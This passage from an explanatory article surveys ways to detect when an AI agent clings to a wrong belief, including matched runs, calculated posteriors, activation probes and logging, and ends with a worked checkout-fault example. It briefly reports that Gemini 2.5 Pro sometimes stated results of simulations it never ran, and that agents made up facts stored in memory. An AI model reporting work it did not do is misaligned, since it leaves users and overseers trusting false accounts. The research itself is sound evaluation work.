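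He and colleagues had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a probability to each step, rather than asking the models for their own probabilities. They instructed this judge to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", including an initial belief before the first step. The scores therefore measure how much the reasoning changed the judge's assessment. If a model lists ten arguments for a claim while remaining unsure of it, the judge may become more confident and the model will look entrenched.

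GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and of two people who each rated about 20 problems (0.88 and 0.72). But this agreement could just mean that the same arguments persuade most readers.

Random errors by the judge would hide entrenchment. When the judge happens to rate a starting belief too high, the next change will look like a fall. If the true slope M is 0.1 and random error accounts for 10% of the variance in the starting ratings, the measured slope will be about 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.01. Errors that affect the starting and final ratings equally would not create this false fall.

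*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) needs no judge because it uses the probabilities a model itself gives to the possible answers. It also notes that earlier experiments with simple synthetic data found violations of the martingale property. But a model's probabilities may not match what it does. Arka Pal and colleagues found that models with well-calibrated confidence did not always act consistently with it, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether a model's reported beliefs fit its decisions. An agent's choice of what to investigate next may be a better guide to its beliefs than the probabilities it gives.

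### Rerunning a task with one change

Researchers can use matched runs to detect entrenchment without measuring confidence. They run the agent on the same question and documents under two conditions and compare how often it reaches the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu varied the order of search results, the history of earlier work and the agent's starting hypothesis.

Whether a changed answer shows an error depends on whether the change in input carries information. Swapping two search results gives no evidence about which is true, so an agent whose answers consistently follow the order is making an error. An agent that follows a user's suggestion may not be, since the suggestion could be evidence. One way to remove this ambiguity would be to tell the agent that its starting hypothesis was chosen at random.

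Xiao and Yu could not include Claude Fable 5 in their test of dead ends because its safety filter blocked the fabricated histories. They also tried manipulating the first search results so that agents would get into a dead end on their own, but many runs finished before the agent reached an ordinary search.

Matched runs can show that a starting belief matters without showing why the agent keeps it. Inserting decisive counter-evidence into the context window tests whether the agent keeps the belief because it hasn't found the evidence against it. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a fault is in the database rather than the payment module, or odds of 4 to 1. It then reads a log entry that is eight times as likely if the payment module is at fault. The odds should fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the agent's confidence drops only to 60%, it has moved by ln(4/1.5) = 0.98 in log-odds, which is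 47% of the ln 8 = 2.08 it should have moved.

A small change is not enough to establish bias. The researcher should also insert an entry that is eight times as likely under a database fault. An agent that moves 47% of the proper amount in both directions is cautious about all evidence, whereas one that responds fully only to support favours its current belief. Two further controls are useful:

- an irrelevant entry of the same length, in case any new text unsettles the agent
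- weak or misleading objections to a correct belief, because a model that gives way to everything would otherwise pass the test

An agent may also fail because it can't work out what its hypothesis predicts, as Gogleva and colleagues found with simulated organisms. Asking the agent separately for those predictions would reveal this problem.

### Comparing beliefs with a calculated posterior

A researcher can calculate what an agent should believe if the probability of each piece of evidence is known. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces a task called ProteinWorld for this purpose. A model must identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. It receives the exact probabilities that link classes to measurements, chooses up to six experiments, and states a probability for every class after each result.

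Filbry and colleagues compare the model with two Bayesian programs. The "passive" program receives the evidence the model collected, so any difference between their beliefs comes from how the model used that evidence. The "active" program chooses its own experiments, so a comparison with it also includes the effect of collecting worse evidence. An agent that searched badly but reasoned well would match the passive program but do worse than the active one.

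They measure the difference from the passive program with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the program gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the agent's probabilities match the posterior, and it grows quickly when the agent nearly rules out an answer that the evidence supports. In the first checkout example, the posterior was 20% for the database and 80% for the payment module. An agent still at 67% for the database would have a divergence of 0.46, and one at 99% would have 3.2. An agent that overreacted and dropped to 5% would have a divergence of 0.14, so the researcher has to check the direction of the error as well as its size.

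Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged substantially after a few experiments. They eventually gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the active program did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it had divergences near zero on the simpler version of the task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active program. On a harder version, where the answer requires simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly and sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python code, its divergence also fell almost to zero.

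Much of what this test detects may therefore be poor arithmetic rather than attachment to a belief. Before calling an agent entrenched, a researcher should give it time to reason and a way to calculate. The models also had every relevant probability available, unlike agents investigating a real fault.

Filbry and colleagues used a second task, the game 20 Questions, to test models when nobody can specify the probabilities. They asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal, and calculated a posterior from those estimates. This tests only whether the model's beliefs are consistent with its own estimates. If the checkout agent believes that warnings are four times as likely under a database fault, the posterior calculated from that estimate will be as overconfident as the agent, and the test will not detect the error.

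A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other before it sees any evidence. In separate conversations, most models broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of the cases, for example by giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Within one conversation, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A developer who asks about a belief in one conversation before showing the model evidence and in another afterwards could therefore mistake this inconsistency for a change in belief.

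### Testing memories with changed circumstances

A stored note may be harmless in the situation that produced it but misleading in another. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* by changing the question while keeping the memory the same. In one experiment, the memory held six film reviews, and every positive one carried the tag "[!]". The researchers then presented a negative review with the tag or a positive one without it. A model that had learned to follow the tag would get either one wrong.

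A change to the question should alter the agent's answer only if the change is relevant. If the agent has the note "checkout timeouts: database fault", a developer might ask what to check first if checkout timed out while the database was idle. The answer should change in that case, but it should stay the same if only the name of the shop changed.

Tran and colleagues' method, FAME, measures how the model's internal state shifts when the question changes, and whether the shift crosses the boundary between the two possible answers. It does not use the answers themselves. They report results as an AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. FAME scored 0.76 to 0.97 in the controlled experiments and 0.72 to 0.86 on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The size of the shift alone was a poor guide, scoring only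 0.08 on negative reviews that kept the tag, probably because a misled model's state barely moves in those cases.

The paper argues that answers alone can't identify false memories, but its evidence is only that models were about equally confident in right and wrong answers. A tester who knows how an answer should change can still check whether it did. Internal states are most useful when generating answers takes a lot of compute, and only people with access to the model's internals can use them.

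The controlled experiments used a small Llama model and ready-made examples rather than notes that an agent had written. They tested whether a lesson was too broad, not whether the model kept it after seeing evidence against it. In one result that does bear on persistence, adding more examples of the old pattern made the model more likely to apply the wrong lesson to mathematics problems where it needed to adapt. An agent that writes a second and third note about database faults may have the same problem.

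### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. Probes might detect an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a run with the hint "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, and "aligned" if it would have given that answer anyway. The two kinds of run can look identical to someone who doesn't also see the model's answer without the hint.

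Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes detected the motivated runs with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. At the end of the reasoning, they distinguished motivated from aligned runs better than GPT-5 nano did after reading all of it. The most effective hint was an answer written into the conversation as if the model had given it, which the model then had to explain. This is similar to an agent rereading its own conclusion.

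These probes would raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose a probe catches 70% of motivated runs and wrongly flags 30% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.77 allows. If 100 of 1,000 runs are motivated, it will flag 70 of those and 270 of the rest, so about one alarm in five will be correct. The results also come from explicit hints and small models, and Mirtaheri and Belkin say researchers still need to test more general tasks and subtler influences.

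A belief that forms early isn't necessarily entrenched. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of the models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost immediately, though the models kept writing as if they hadn't settled on one. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. The models seem to have settled early mainly when they could already recall the answer.

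Boppana and colleagues also used a method that needs no access to activations, in which they cut the reasoning short at various points and asked the model to answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a similar method to find the point at which a model settles on its answer, and trains probes to find that point with less computation. The paper also measures how often a probe signals too early or not at all. A developer could locate this point for an agent and then check whether later contrary evidence had any effect. Neither method shows whether the evidence justified the belief.

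### Monitoring systems without known answers

Most working agents deal with questions whose answers nobody has yet. Developers can still keep the records they would need to trace a false belief:

- **Searches:** each query, the agent's leading hypothesis when it wrote the query, and every result, including those it did not open.
- **Reading:** which documents the agent opened and which lines it actually received.
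- **Beliefs:** its probability for each candidate before and after each result, and what each candidate predicted.
- **Memory:** what it stored, when, and on what evidence.
- **Actions:** what it changed, and what else changed at the same time.

The developer can also use these records to directly estimate r, the chance that contrary evidence passes the agent's filter. The developer samples documents at random from the whole collection, has someone mark whether each one supports or contradicts the agent's belief, and checks how many of each kind the agent's searches returned.

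Stored claims need provenance, a record of where each came from. In a study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues propose recording the source's version, when it was observed, the remaining uncertainty, and any later conclusions that depend on the claim. If the claim proves false, the agent can then find and withdraw those conclusions. They judged that provenance would have caught the mistake in 36 of the runs. In 20 it was the most direct remedy, mostly because an agent had made up a fact that a rule against unsourced claims would have kept out of memory. But provenance wouldn't have caught the problem with the checkout agent's searches, since every warning it cited was real.

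Wang and colleagues rated an independent reader of unused evidence above any other safeguard. This reader should work from the raw results, because the agent's summary may already omit the contrary evidence. It should also estimate how likely each result is under each candidate before it learns which candidate the agent chose. A reader built on the same model may still make the same mistake, and no reader can find a document that the agent never retrieved without running its own searches.

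A reader told that a run failed can find warning signs in almost anything. Developers should therefore include successful runs and count how often the reader finds warning signs in those too.

### What each method can find

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | Beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions | Beliefs that predictably move further in the direction they already lean | Misses an agent that never updates; flags underconfident hunches |
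| Matched runs | Control over the starting conditions and many repeats | Harm from a seeded hypothesis, result order or history | Can confuse bias with reasonable trust or with word matching in search |
| Inserted counter-evidence | Evidence of known strength | Failure to use evidence | Passes an agent that gives way to any objection, unless there are controls |
| Calculated posterior | The probability of the evidence under each hypothesis | Overreaction and underreaction | Can mistake poor arithmetic for bias |
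| Changed circumstances | Knowledge of which changes should matter | Notes that are too broad | Misses false notes that the questions don't touch |
| Activation probes | Access to the model's internals and labelled examples | Influences missing from the written reasoning | Raises false alarms; can mistake knowledge for early commitment |
| Logs and an independent reader | Full trajectories, including unopened results | The stage at which evidence dropped out | Subject to hindsight; may share the agent's blind spots |

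### Diagnosing the checkout agent

Suppose the checkout timeouts have come back three times, and each time the agent has blamed the database. The developer has a copy of the system from the latest incident and can rerun the agent on it. The numbers below are invented.

The developer first checks the agent's logs and finds that all 12 of its queries contain the word "database" and that none of the results came from the payment log. The developer then draws a random sample of log entries from the incident. A colleague who doesn't know the agent's theory marks 20 as pointing to the database and 40 as pointing elsewhere. The agent's searches had returned 18 of the 20 (90%) but only 6 of the 40 (15%), so the agent failed to obtain most of the contrary evidence, and r is about 0.15/0.90 = 0.17.

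It also gave too much weight to the evidence it did find. After reading one warning, it raised its confidence from 67% to 89%, but the earlier calculation supports only 71%.

The developer next tests whether the stored note is responsible, using 50 pairs of runs, one run in each pair with the note and one without. The agent blames the database in 42 of the runs with the note and 27 of the runs without it. The outcome is the same in both runs of 29 pairs (the agent blames the database in 24 and doesn't in 5), so only the other 21 pairs help show whether the note has an effect. In 18 of those, the agent blames the database only with the note, and in 3, only without it. If the note had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 600 tries.

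Without the note, the agent is wrong in 27 of 50 runs, so the note can't be the whole explanation. The first log entry the agent reads is still the slow database query. When the developer moves that entry further down, the number of wrong runs falls to 11.

To test whether the agent would use the missing evidence, the developer restores the original order and the note, then places the payment log in the context window. The agent correctly blames the payment module in 41 of 50 runs, compared with 6 of 50 when it receives an irrelevant log of the same length. In the nine failed runs, the developer asks how often long payment waits should occur if the database is at fault. In seven, the agent answers "often", so it didn't recognise the waits as counter-evidence. In the other two, it answers "rarely" but still blames the database.

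Based on where the evidence was lost, the developer has the agent search every component's log before it settles on a cause, and replaces the note with "Changed a database setting; timeouts stopped as traffic fell; cause not established." The agent then blames the database in 7 of 50 new runs. To check that the agent hasn't simply learned to avoid that answer, the developer also reruns 50 old incidents in which the database was at fault. The agent identifies the database in 46 of them, compared with 47 before the change.
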